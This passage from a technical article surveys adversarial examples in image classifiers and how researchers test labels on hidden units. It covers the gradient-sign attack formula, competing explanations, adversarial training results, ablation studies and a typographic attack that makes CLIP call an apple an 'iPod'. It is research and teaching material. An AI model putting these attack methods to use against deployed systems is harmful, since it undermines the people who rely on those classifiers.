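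*η* = *ε* · sign(∂*J*/∂*x*)

Here *J* is the loss for the correct label. The program calculates whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss, then moves every value by epsilon in the direction that increases it. An epsilon of 1, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. On digits, an epsilon of 64 was easy to see but left the digits readable, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Later attacks mostly use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and trims the total change back to the permitted size after each one.

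### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial images as rare pockets in the space of images, and others blamed them on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are instead too linear. Suppose that a class's score is simply a weighted sum of the inputs, *s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Changing each input by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

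Σ *w*ᵢ · *ε* sign(*w*ᵢ) = *ε* Σ |*w*ᵢ| = *εmn*,

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the mean absolute weight. No pixel changes by more than epsilon, however large the image is, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to *n*.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and the network receives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so an epsilon of 1 becomes 1/255. The score then shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the other scores stay the same, the softmax odds of that class against any other increase 365-fold.

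Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each pixel value moves up or down by *ε* at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The shift is zero on average, and its typical size is *ε*√(Σ *w*ᵢ²). With weights of equal magnitude, this is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. The adversarial perturbation therefore produces a shift √*n*, or 388, times as large. This also explains why adding random noise to the training images is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it, the error rate on adversarial digits stayed between 86% and 90%.

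The argument applies to deep networks if they are roughly linear over short distances, even though they are not weighted sums. Simple linear classifiers are also vulnerable, which supports the argument. One that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the perturbed digits. The argument also helps explain why perturbations transfer between classifiers, since classifiers trained on the same task should learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread a digit perturbed to fool the deep network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

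The evidence against it comes from the path between the original image and the perturbed one. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many flat-sided regions, a fact used in the proof by Hein and colleagues. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the perturbation than in random directions. This refutes the assumption of exact linearity, but small changes may still add up, since a path can cross many regions while the score keeps rising.

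More importantly, the linear account doesn't explain why the weights have the pattern they do. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, the perturbation is a map of the weights' signs. It looks unrelated to either digit to a person, even though the classifier learned its weights from real 3s and 7s.

### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class that people don't notice. It defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to every image.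 A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. One example might be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and then built a new training set from its adversarial images:

1. They picked a target class for each training image.
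2. They perturbed the image until the network assigned it to that class. The changes were at most about 2.3 per pixel value on average (root mean square, on the 0 to 255 scale).
3. They replaced the correct label with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, unperturbed photographs with correct labels.

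One version used target classes picked at random. The other shifted each class to a fixed wrong one, so all dogs got the same wrong label. The same was done with a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
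| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for shifted labels is stronger evidence, even though the accuracy is lower. A network that had learned only from the visible animals would give every ordinary dog the same wrong label and score close to zero. The new network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real dogs from perturbations added to pictures of other things.

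*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) argued that the perturbations in the random-label version may also contain faint traces of robust features, and attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to them. Such traces are less likely to explain the result with shifted labels, because they would have to outweigh a fully visible object that points to the wrong answer.

Under this hypothesis, perturbations transfer to a second network because both networks use the same hidden patterns. Architectures that learn well from the mislabelled images should then also be easy to fool with perturbations made for the first network. Ilyas and colleagues tested five architectures and found this relationship.

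If this account is right, a class output labelled "dog" responds partly to real patterns that accompany dogs in photographs, so the label doesn't quite describe what the output tracks. The label can still be correct on its statistical reading, as "baseball" can be for an output that responds to red stitching. An adversarial image contains the pattern without the dog, so the output responds correctly to its own feature, and the response counts as an error only because people labelled the output "dog".

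The label may be hard to correct because there may be no word for the pattern. The images usually generated to show what most activates a unit don't help much either because, as Ilyas and colleagues object, the penalty for unnatural images hides features that the network uses.

### Perturbations without a useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a perturbation can fool a network without containing a pattern that really predicts the wrong class. He changed the search to find perturbations that made one network assign an image to the wrong class while ten others, trained in the same way from different random weights, still classified it correctly. A truly predictive pattern should affect all eleven networks, so this search avoids it.

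The attack was almost as successful as before, fooling its target network 98.6% of the time, against 99.6% for the standard method. But the new perturbations fooled a freshly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, against 52.1%. They also taught a new network almost nothing useful. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels and got these results:

| Perturbations in the training images | New network gives the correct class | New network gives the shifted class |
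|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With his perturbations, the network learned the visible objects under their wrong names. Even with standard perturbations, the visible object had more influence than the perturbation in this version of the experiment, but the perturbation had more influence when he limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel.

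He also built a task with no hidden pattern for a network to use. The images were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. An ideal classifier would resist changes of up to 45% of the range from black to white. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.5%. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the errors.

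In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial images come from useful features, and their paper does acknowledge that some may not. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their view of transfer, since the perturbations that failed to transfer between networks were also not useful for training. The remaining disagreement is about how common each kind of adversarial image is.

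In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this. They first replicated both experiments. Networks trained on standard perturbations reached 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted labels, but only 11.3% and 7.8% with Nakkiran's perturbations. They then attacked a CIFAR-10 network and checked how much each successful perturbation changed the answers of four other networks with the same architecture and training. They counted an effect as negligible if it was less than a tenth of the usual difference between real images of the two classes.

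The share of successful perturbations that had a negligible effect on the other networks fell from 64.3% at an epsilon of 1 to 39.6% at 3, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. The smallest attacks can thus succeed by exploiting quirks of a single network, while larger ones mostly alter features that the networks share. Attacks that rely on these quirks are also fragile. After a random flip, crop, small rotation and change of colour, about 86% of the images designed not to transfer regained their correct label, but 95% of the standard adversarial images kept the wrong one.

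A misfire that disappears after a slight shift of the image, or after retraining, is poor evidence that the unit tracks some hidden feature. It is better evidence of an error in one particular set of weights, and the unit's label may still accurately describe its response to nearly all other images.

### Features that share units

A third explanation concerns how networks store features. A network may need to represent more features than it has units. It can do this by giving each feature its own combination of activations, or direction, instead of a unit of its own. With more directions than units, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and direction *v*ᵢ, with a length of one, the reading of feature *j* is

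*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ),

with the sum taken over all the other features. The first term is the feature's own strength and the rest is interference.

As an invented example, suppose that "dog" overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each. An ordinary photograph contains two of them at full strength, which adds 0.2 to the reading for "dog", and a threshold in the network can remove that. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 each adds 1.0, as much as a real dog would. As in the linear account, small changes add up, but here they add up across features as well as pixels.

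Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability on small networks that had to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When features appeared less often, the networks packed more of them into each unit (greater superposition) and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples, apart from a dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, training the networks on adversarial inputs reduced superposition.

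Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is less direct. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for versions of ResNet18 trained to be more robust, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Adversarial images also activated about 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the last group of layers. But Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable, because nobody has a way to directly change the amount of superposition in such a network.

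Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this information through fewer units than there are classes. The researchers calculated the most effective perturbation from the network's weights. It changes each input in proportion to that input's overlap with the difference between the two classes' directions. Perturbations found by an ordinary attack pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the network had as many units as classes, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

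The same task suggests why perturbations transfer between networks. With independent inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and perturbations transferred only 5% of the time. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, the figure rose to 98%.

The researchers then inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. When an attack changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car", it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between the classes. Across attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two units, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-unit network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit network, so the stronger correlation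 comes from a rather unrealistic network. However, without any narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They looked mainly at class directions near the output, so the low correlation in the ten-unit network doesn't rule out interference between features in earlier layers.

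A network could use hidden predictive patterns as features and store those features in superposition, so the two explanations are compatible. The training experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't distinguish between them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from mislabelled adversarial images because the perturbations activate overlapping mixtures of useful features.

If a hidden unit takes part in several features, its activation combines their contributions, and a label such as "face detector" describes at most the largest one. The label might be accurate for ordinary images, where the other contributions are usually small, but fail when an attacker increases many of them at once.

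The label may also belong to a direction rather than a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues grouped similar activation patterns in an early layer of a ResNet-50 and used the centre of each group as a direction. The top images for these directions were more alike, by an automated measure of similarity, than those for single units.

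### Adversarial training and current robustness

The main defence is to train on perturbed images. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within epsilon:

min over weights *θ* of E[ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

Adversarial training attacks the current version of the network at each step and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%.

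According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training works because it stops the network from relying on non-robust features. Elimadi (2026) connects that explanation to superposition in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. He trained small networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, so the same units had fewer features to represent. But the weak features were thirty times smaller than the strong ones by design, so a perturbation could easily overwhelm them. The result shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't establish that it operates in image networks.

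Crawford and colleagues give figures for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| Epsilon of 3 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| Epsilon of 8 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| Epsilon of 16 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The gain is large, but it reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images and mostly disappears once epsilon is large enough. Crawford and colleagues also estimated that altering the features similar networks share takes an average perturbation of about 3.3 for ordinary networks and 13 for adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training therefore made the features themselves harder to change, beyond any protection it gave against the quirks of a single network.

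*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives ImageNet results for four strong robust classifiers under AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, with an epsilon of 4.

| Network | Unperturbed images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

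The researchers consulted the public ranking of robust networks in February 2025, so better figures may exist now. An attacker could change the answer of even Swin-L, the most robust of the four, on more than a fifth of the photographs it had classified correctly, without changing any pixel value by more than 4 out of 255. A class label on a robust network's output is more reliable than the same label on an ordinary network's when faint patterns are added to an image, but only up to the epsilon used in training or slightly beyond. This robustness also does not guarantee that the network will classify unusual images as people do.

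## Single units measured, removed and attacked

A hidden unit's label is a hypothesis, and the simplest way to test it is to count the unit's responses to ordinary images. Researchers can also remove the unit and see what the network does worse, or attack the network and see how the unit's activation changes. A label can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### A face neuron trained without labels

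Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer network on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Training adjusted the weights so that each stage of the network could rebuild its input from its own activity, while a penalty kept most of that activity low. The researchers wanted to know whether a unit for faces would arise without labels, like the grandmother cells that some neuroscientists had proposed.

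The researchers tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random objects from ImageNet. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the most accurate one. The best unit in the network classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Always answering "no face" would have been right for 64.8% of them.

| Way of telling faces from other images | Accuracy |
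|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training on frames without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

The unit made about 6,770 errors, roughly half as many as always answering "no" would produce. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of these were missed faces and how many were false alarms. At the extremes, the unit could have detected 48% of the faces with no false alarms, or detected every face but also responded to 28% of the images without one. If it was equally accurate on images with and without faces, its precision would be only 19% in a collection where 5% of images contain a face.

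Each simple filter was a random piece of a training image, which the researchers compared with the test images pixel by pixel. One filter reached 74% accuracy, so a crude template achieved about half of the unit's advantage over always answering "no". The faces also came from a different collection than the other images, so a unit could gain some accuracy from differences in framing or background.

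Other results support the label. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when the researchers removed frames with faces from the training set, so the unit's performance depended on training with faces. The test images that activated the unit most showed faces, and so did an image synthesised to activate it. The unit also still responded when they enlarged, shifted or turned a small set of faces. But these last tests only show that faces activate the unit, and provide little evidence about what else does.

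Yosinski and colleagues offer less formal evidence for conv5_151, the face detector they found in a network trained on ImageNet. They moved in front of a webcam and loaded photographs, and saw that the unit kept responding to human and animal faces despite changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings. They did not count hits or false alarms. A live camera is good for finding unexpected responses, such as conv5_2's response to flowers, but it can't show how common they are.

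### One unit, several selectivity scores

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then recorded the activations of 5,210 hidden units: 233 filters in the fifth convolutional layer, 2,738 units in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). For each unit they calculated several scores that other researchers had used as evidence of selectivity.

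The scores disagree sharply about the same unit. One example is fc6.1199, whose favourite class is the Monarch butterfly.

| Score | Definition | Result for fc6.1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image does | No |
| Precision in the top 60 | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the class | 98% |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂), where *μ*₁ is the mean activation for the class and *μ*₂ the mean for all other images | 0.92 |
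| Recall with perfect precision | Share of the class that activates the unit more than any image of another class | Less than 5% |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the threshold where the difference is largest | 0.82 |

This unit counts as a butterfly detector under the rule that more than 75% of the 60 images that activate a unit most must show the same thing. Of its top 60 images, 59 are Monarchs. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images gives a hit rate of 5%. The other Monarchs are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all.

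A lower threshold catches most of the butterflies but also catches many other images. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the highest informedness, more than 99% of the images that activate the unit are not Monarchs, though the share calculated from their other figures is slightly lower. They call this the false-alarm rate. That term usually means the share of images without Monarchs that activate the unit, which here can be no higher than about 13%. The two numbers differ so much because only one image in 580 shows a Monarch.

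This rarity makes the test very demanding. Even a unit with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a precision of only 14% on these images. If half the images were Monarchs, an informedness of 0.82 would mean that fc6.1199 was right 91% of the time. That is better than the 85.6% that Bau and colleagues reported for their "airplane" unit, which was also averaged over images with and without the object. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, while Bau and colleagues report units that match a diverse set of objects. The units may nevertheless be similar, because much of the disagreement is about how rare the object should be in the test and how often a detector may be wrong.

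Some of the CCMAS scores are misleading under any standard of selectivity. Most images leave a typical unit at zero. For fc6.1199, this was true of 596,734 images, or 83%. The average for the other classes is then so low that many classes can score highly. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", while the class with the most images in its top group was "orangutan". In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but such a score does not by itself show extreme selectivity for a class. In principle, a unit that responded only to a single picture of a maypole would get a perfect score of 1.

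No hidden unit came close to meeting the strict reading of its label. The highest recall at perfect precision was 8%, for another butterfly unit, fc7.255. At least one image of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

Gale and colleagues also synthesised 100 images to activate each unit, showed them together to five or six volunteers and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of units in the fifth convolutional layer and 3.1% in fc6, compared with 59.3% of class outputs. Even agreement among volunteers didn't establish what a unit was selective for. They saw dogs in the images for conv5.183, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

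### Overlap scores and buses

AlexNet is an old network, so Gale and colleagues also examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had labelled automatically. The labelling method uses the same overlap score and 0.04 cut-off that Bau and colleagues used. This cut-off is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area.

The method had labelled 49 units in three networks as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues tested them on 100,000 photographs, including 300 of school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. Nearly every bus activated these units, and each unit's average activation was higher for buses than for other images. One unit in VGG-16 averaged 131.9 for buses and 16.1 for everything else, yet only 45 of the 100 images that activated it most showed buses. The best of the 49 units had 58 buses in its top 100, and nine units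 had none. One of those nine had the highest overlap score in the version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet.

This test is also somewhat unfair. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if it contains a bus. The overlap score avoids this problem because it uses the positions of objects within images. But single labels can hardly explain why none of a unit's top 100 photographs is labelled as a bus. That unit evidently responds more strongly to something else, which buses have to some degree.

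### Features that have no class

Gale and colleagues suggest that fc6.1199 detects an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. A defender of labels could add that the unit may detect this feature very well, in which case its low scores would only mean that the feature is not one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

ImageNet has no face class. If conv5_151 responded to every face and to nothing else, its top images would include lions, cats and people photographed with trombones, which all belong to different classes. Every selectivity score based on those classes would therefore be low, even though the unit detected faces perfectly.

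A unit that responds to part of an object, or to a texture, can be mistaken for a detector of the whole object. *Feature Visualization*, an online article about synthesised images, shows a unit that responds most strongly to photographs of animal faces, but the image synthesised for it suggests that it may respond to snouts. A snout detector would do poorly if tested as a dog detector, since it would miss dogs seen from behind and respond to bears.

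The reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the original label. If fc6.1199 detects a pattern of orange and black, "butterfly detector" was wrong on the strict reading and perhaps also on the statistical one. The new label also needs to be tested by counting the unit's responses to images with and without the pattern. Otherwise, any misfire could be explained by an unnamed feature. No one has such images for most units, so researchers have begun to automate both the labelling and the testing.

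### How researchers test labels now

Many new labelling methods still begin with the images that activate a unit most. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects about 30 such images for each unit and crops them to the part that contributed to the activation. A model such as CLIP then converts each crop into a list of numbers that represents its content. The system averages these lists and picks the label whose numbers are closest to the average, or no label if none is close enough. This is much faster than asking people, and averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds. But the label still depends on the very top of a unit's activation range, where fc6.1199 looks like a near-perfect butterfly detector.

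Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores used to judge how well a label fits a unit. They started with labels that they knew or took to be correct and spoiled them in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they randomly deleted half of the marks that said an image contained the concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of marks by adding new ones to random images, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases, and they required a fall of at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

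The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell. "Precision" and "hit rate" again describe the unit's responses, not the label's predictions.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 93.6% | 99.8% |
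| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

As with the imagined "pet" unit, you can't tell from precision that a label is too broad, a weakness of every method that looks only at top images. The hit rate ignores the unit's responses to anything outside the labelled images, so it can't show that a label is too narrow.

Accuracy fails because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, doubling the marks changes the answer for only one more image in every 1,000, so the score barely changes. The difference in mean activation fails the missing-labels test for a related reason. The few images that lose their labels hardly affect the average of the large group they join. CCMAS, which was not one of the 18 scores, compares the same two averages.

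Correlation, by contrast, passed easily, and it was also the best score for picking out the correct label for units whose function the researchers knew. To save effort, some earlier work had calculated correlation on a sample of half top images and half random ones. On such a sample, correlation fell for only 60.3% of units in the extra-labels test, because it had become too similar to precision.

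Intersection over union passed both tests, even though it was the score used to label the doubtful bus detectors. It can rank a good label above a worse one, but a cut-off of 0.04 still accepts labels that fit poorly.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests labels on images that were not used to produce them. The method first discards units without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times their median. It then takes each unit's top 20 images, sorts them into groups of similar-looking images and proposes two labels for each group. An image generator creates new pictures from each label. The label's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

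For one unit in ResNet-18, the method proposed two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The first had an activation rate of 26% and the second 98%, so the method dropped the first. Across a layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. Part of this gain comes from discarding every label that scored below the initial average before averaging the rest. Without that step, the average was 72.9%, which is still a clear improvement.

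An activation rate is a hit rate, however, so it does not measure how many of the unit's responses the label explains. Suppose that a label applies to one photograph in 1,000 and that 86% of those photographs activate the unit. By definition, 1% of all photographs activate it. The unit's precision for that label is then 0.086% / 1%, or 8.6%, which leaves most of its responses unexplained. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based only on generated images have this problem in general, because they do not include images of everything the label excludes.

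### Removing a unit

All these scores measure what activates a unit. A functional label also implies something about how the rest of the network uses the activation, and removing the unit tests this more directly.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. Removing the most selective units did not do the most damage. In a network trained on digits, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity (the score Gale and colleagues call CCMAS) and the damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. They warned that studying highly selective units might be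 misleading, but added that they had measured selectivity only for classes and that features might be different.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

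Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Because the worst result out of 365 classes could look bad by chance, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which are mixtures of all the units in a layer, and found that the worst-hit class lost less. A simple program given only how well each unit matched various concepts correctly predicted which class would lose the most accuracy 38.7% of the time, when guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

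The two sets of results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say. They found the same weak link between a unit's selectivity and the overall damage from removing it. Each selective unit matters, but only to a few classes.

Several of these units also support the reply about features without a class. One responded to trade signs on a white background, and removing it did the most damage to "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". No class-based score would have yielded a common label for those three. Another responded to wheels, and removing it damaged classes in which wheels are important.

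The network still recognised many waterfalls after the waterfall unit was removed, so this "waterfall detector" must be only one of several units that carry the information. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that this redundancy makes the results of removing units hard to interpret. If several units carry the same information, removing one of them may do no damage even though the information is essential. Removal also can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network had already adapted to them during training.

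They therefore changed the training instead. Ordinary training minimises the classification loss, and they added a term that depends on the average selectivity of the hidden units:

loss = classification loss − *α* · (average selectivity)

A negative *α* penalizes selectivity, and a positive one rewards it. Penalizing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on a reduced version of ImageNet by more than two points. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell to 40% of the usual level, and lost about two points when selectivity was close to zero. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. The researchers also checked whether the networks had moved their selectivity from single units to combinations of units, and found that this did not explain the results.

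A network can therefore classify images well without units that prefer particular classes. This doesn't contradict the result for the bed unit, because an ordinary network that has such a unit does rely on it to recognize bedrooms. Leavitt and Morcos varied selectivity for classes, which Morcos and colleagues had also measured, so a network with a low score might still have units for wheels or faces.

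For faces, the closest experiment is in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, where Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained one network both to identify people from their faces and to recognise objects. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces impaired face identification much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the opposite. The network had separated the two tasks without being trained to do so. Because the face task was to tell one face from another, the result supports a label such as "used in identifying faces" but doesn't establish that any of the filters signals whether a face is present.

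Removing units from a classifier shows up only as a change in accuracy, but in an image generator the effect is visible in the picture. *GAN Dissection* (2018) removes units from a network that generates pictures of churches and their surroundings. The more "tree" units the researchers switched off, the fewer trees appeared, while the buildings remained. The same set of units worked for every picture. "Tree" is a good functional label here because the later layers turn these units' activity into trees. However, the label describes what the units cause, and they cannot respond to the wrong thing in a photograph because the generator does not take one as input.

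### Attacking a unit

An adversarial attack can switch a unit on when its object is absent, which is the reverse of removing the unit. Bau and colleagues used their labelled units to examine a scene classifier under attack. In one example, a slightly perturbed photograph of a ski resort looked unchanged to people, but the network classified it as a bedroom.

The study ranked units by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to recognise a class. An attack that made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom mainly lowered the activations of units important for ski resorts and raised those of units important for bedrooms. The same pattern appeared across many images and target classes. The attacks changed the network's answer by acting on the same units that it uses to classify ordinary photographs.

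A misfire can count for or against a unit's label, depending on how the label is read. Suppose that the "bed" unit responds strongly to the perturbed ski slope. This refutes "bed detector" on the strict reading, because there is no bed in the picture, but supports it on the functional reading, because the layers above use the unit's activity as evidence of a bed and the network therefore classifies the image as a bedroom. If those layers did not use the unit's activity, raising its activation would not have helped the attacker.

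The attack targeted the final answer, so units with a strong influence on that answer would naturally change the most. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these units matter for "bedroom" than that any of them signals beds in particular. If the network stores its features in superposition, an attacker might also raise a unit's activation through a feature other than the one in its label.

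Attacking a hidden unit directly would test the label "bed" more closely. One could raise only that unit's activation and check whether all scenes with beds, including hostels and hotel rooms, become more likely while kitchens do not. The removal experiments by Zhou and colleagues provide half of this test, since they show which classes the network recognizes less accurately when the unit is removed.

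### Units that respond to written words

Sometimes an unexpected response is neither an error nor the result of an attack. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) examined units in CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text from the internet. One unit responded to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the written word "spider".

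The pictures and the word that activate this unit look little alike but share a subject, and treating them alike would help a model match images with captions. The label "detector of red and blue costumes" therefore seems too narrow, though someone who had tested the unit only with photographs might have chosen it and counted the responses to the drawings and the word as misfires.

The wider label also predicts new errors. If CLIP treats a written word much like a picture of the thing it names, a word in the wrong place should mislead it. Goh and colleagues stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This attack requires only pen and paper, with no calculated perturbation, and it exploits the same property that makes the units' responses to words sensible.

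The flowers that activated conv5_2 are a different case. Flowers and dog faces have no obvious subject in common, and so far nobody has proposed a single label that covers both. To decide whether a response is a misfire or a sign that the label is too narrow, one needs a wider label that also predicts the unit's other responses. A label stretched only to cover the exceptions already found, such as "dog faces or flowers on blankets", would not predict the other responses.

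## Perturbations made for networks that bias human judgement

Perturbations that fool one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to real patterns in photographs that people do not notice. A faint pattern might still influence people's choices. Two overlapping teams, based mostly at Google, tested this in experiments published in 2018 and 2023.

### Ten networks behind a simulated retina

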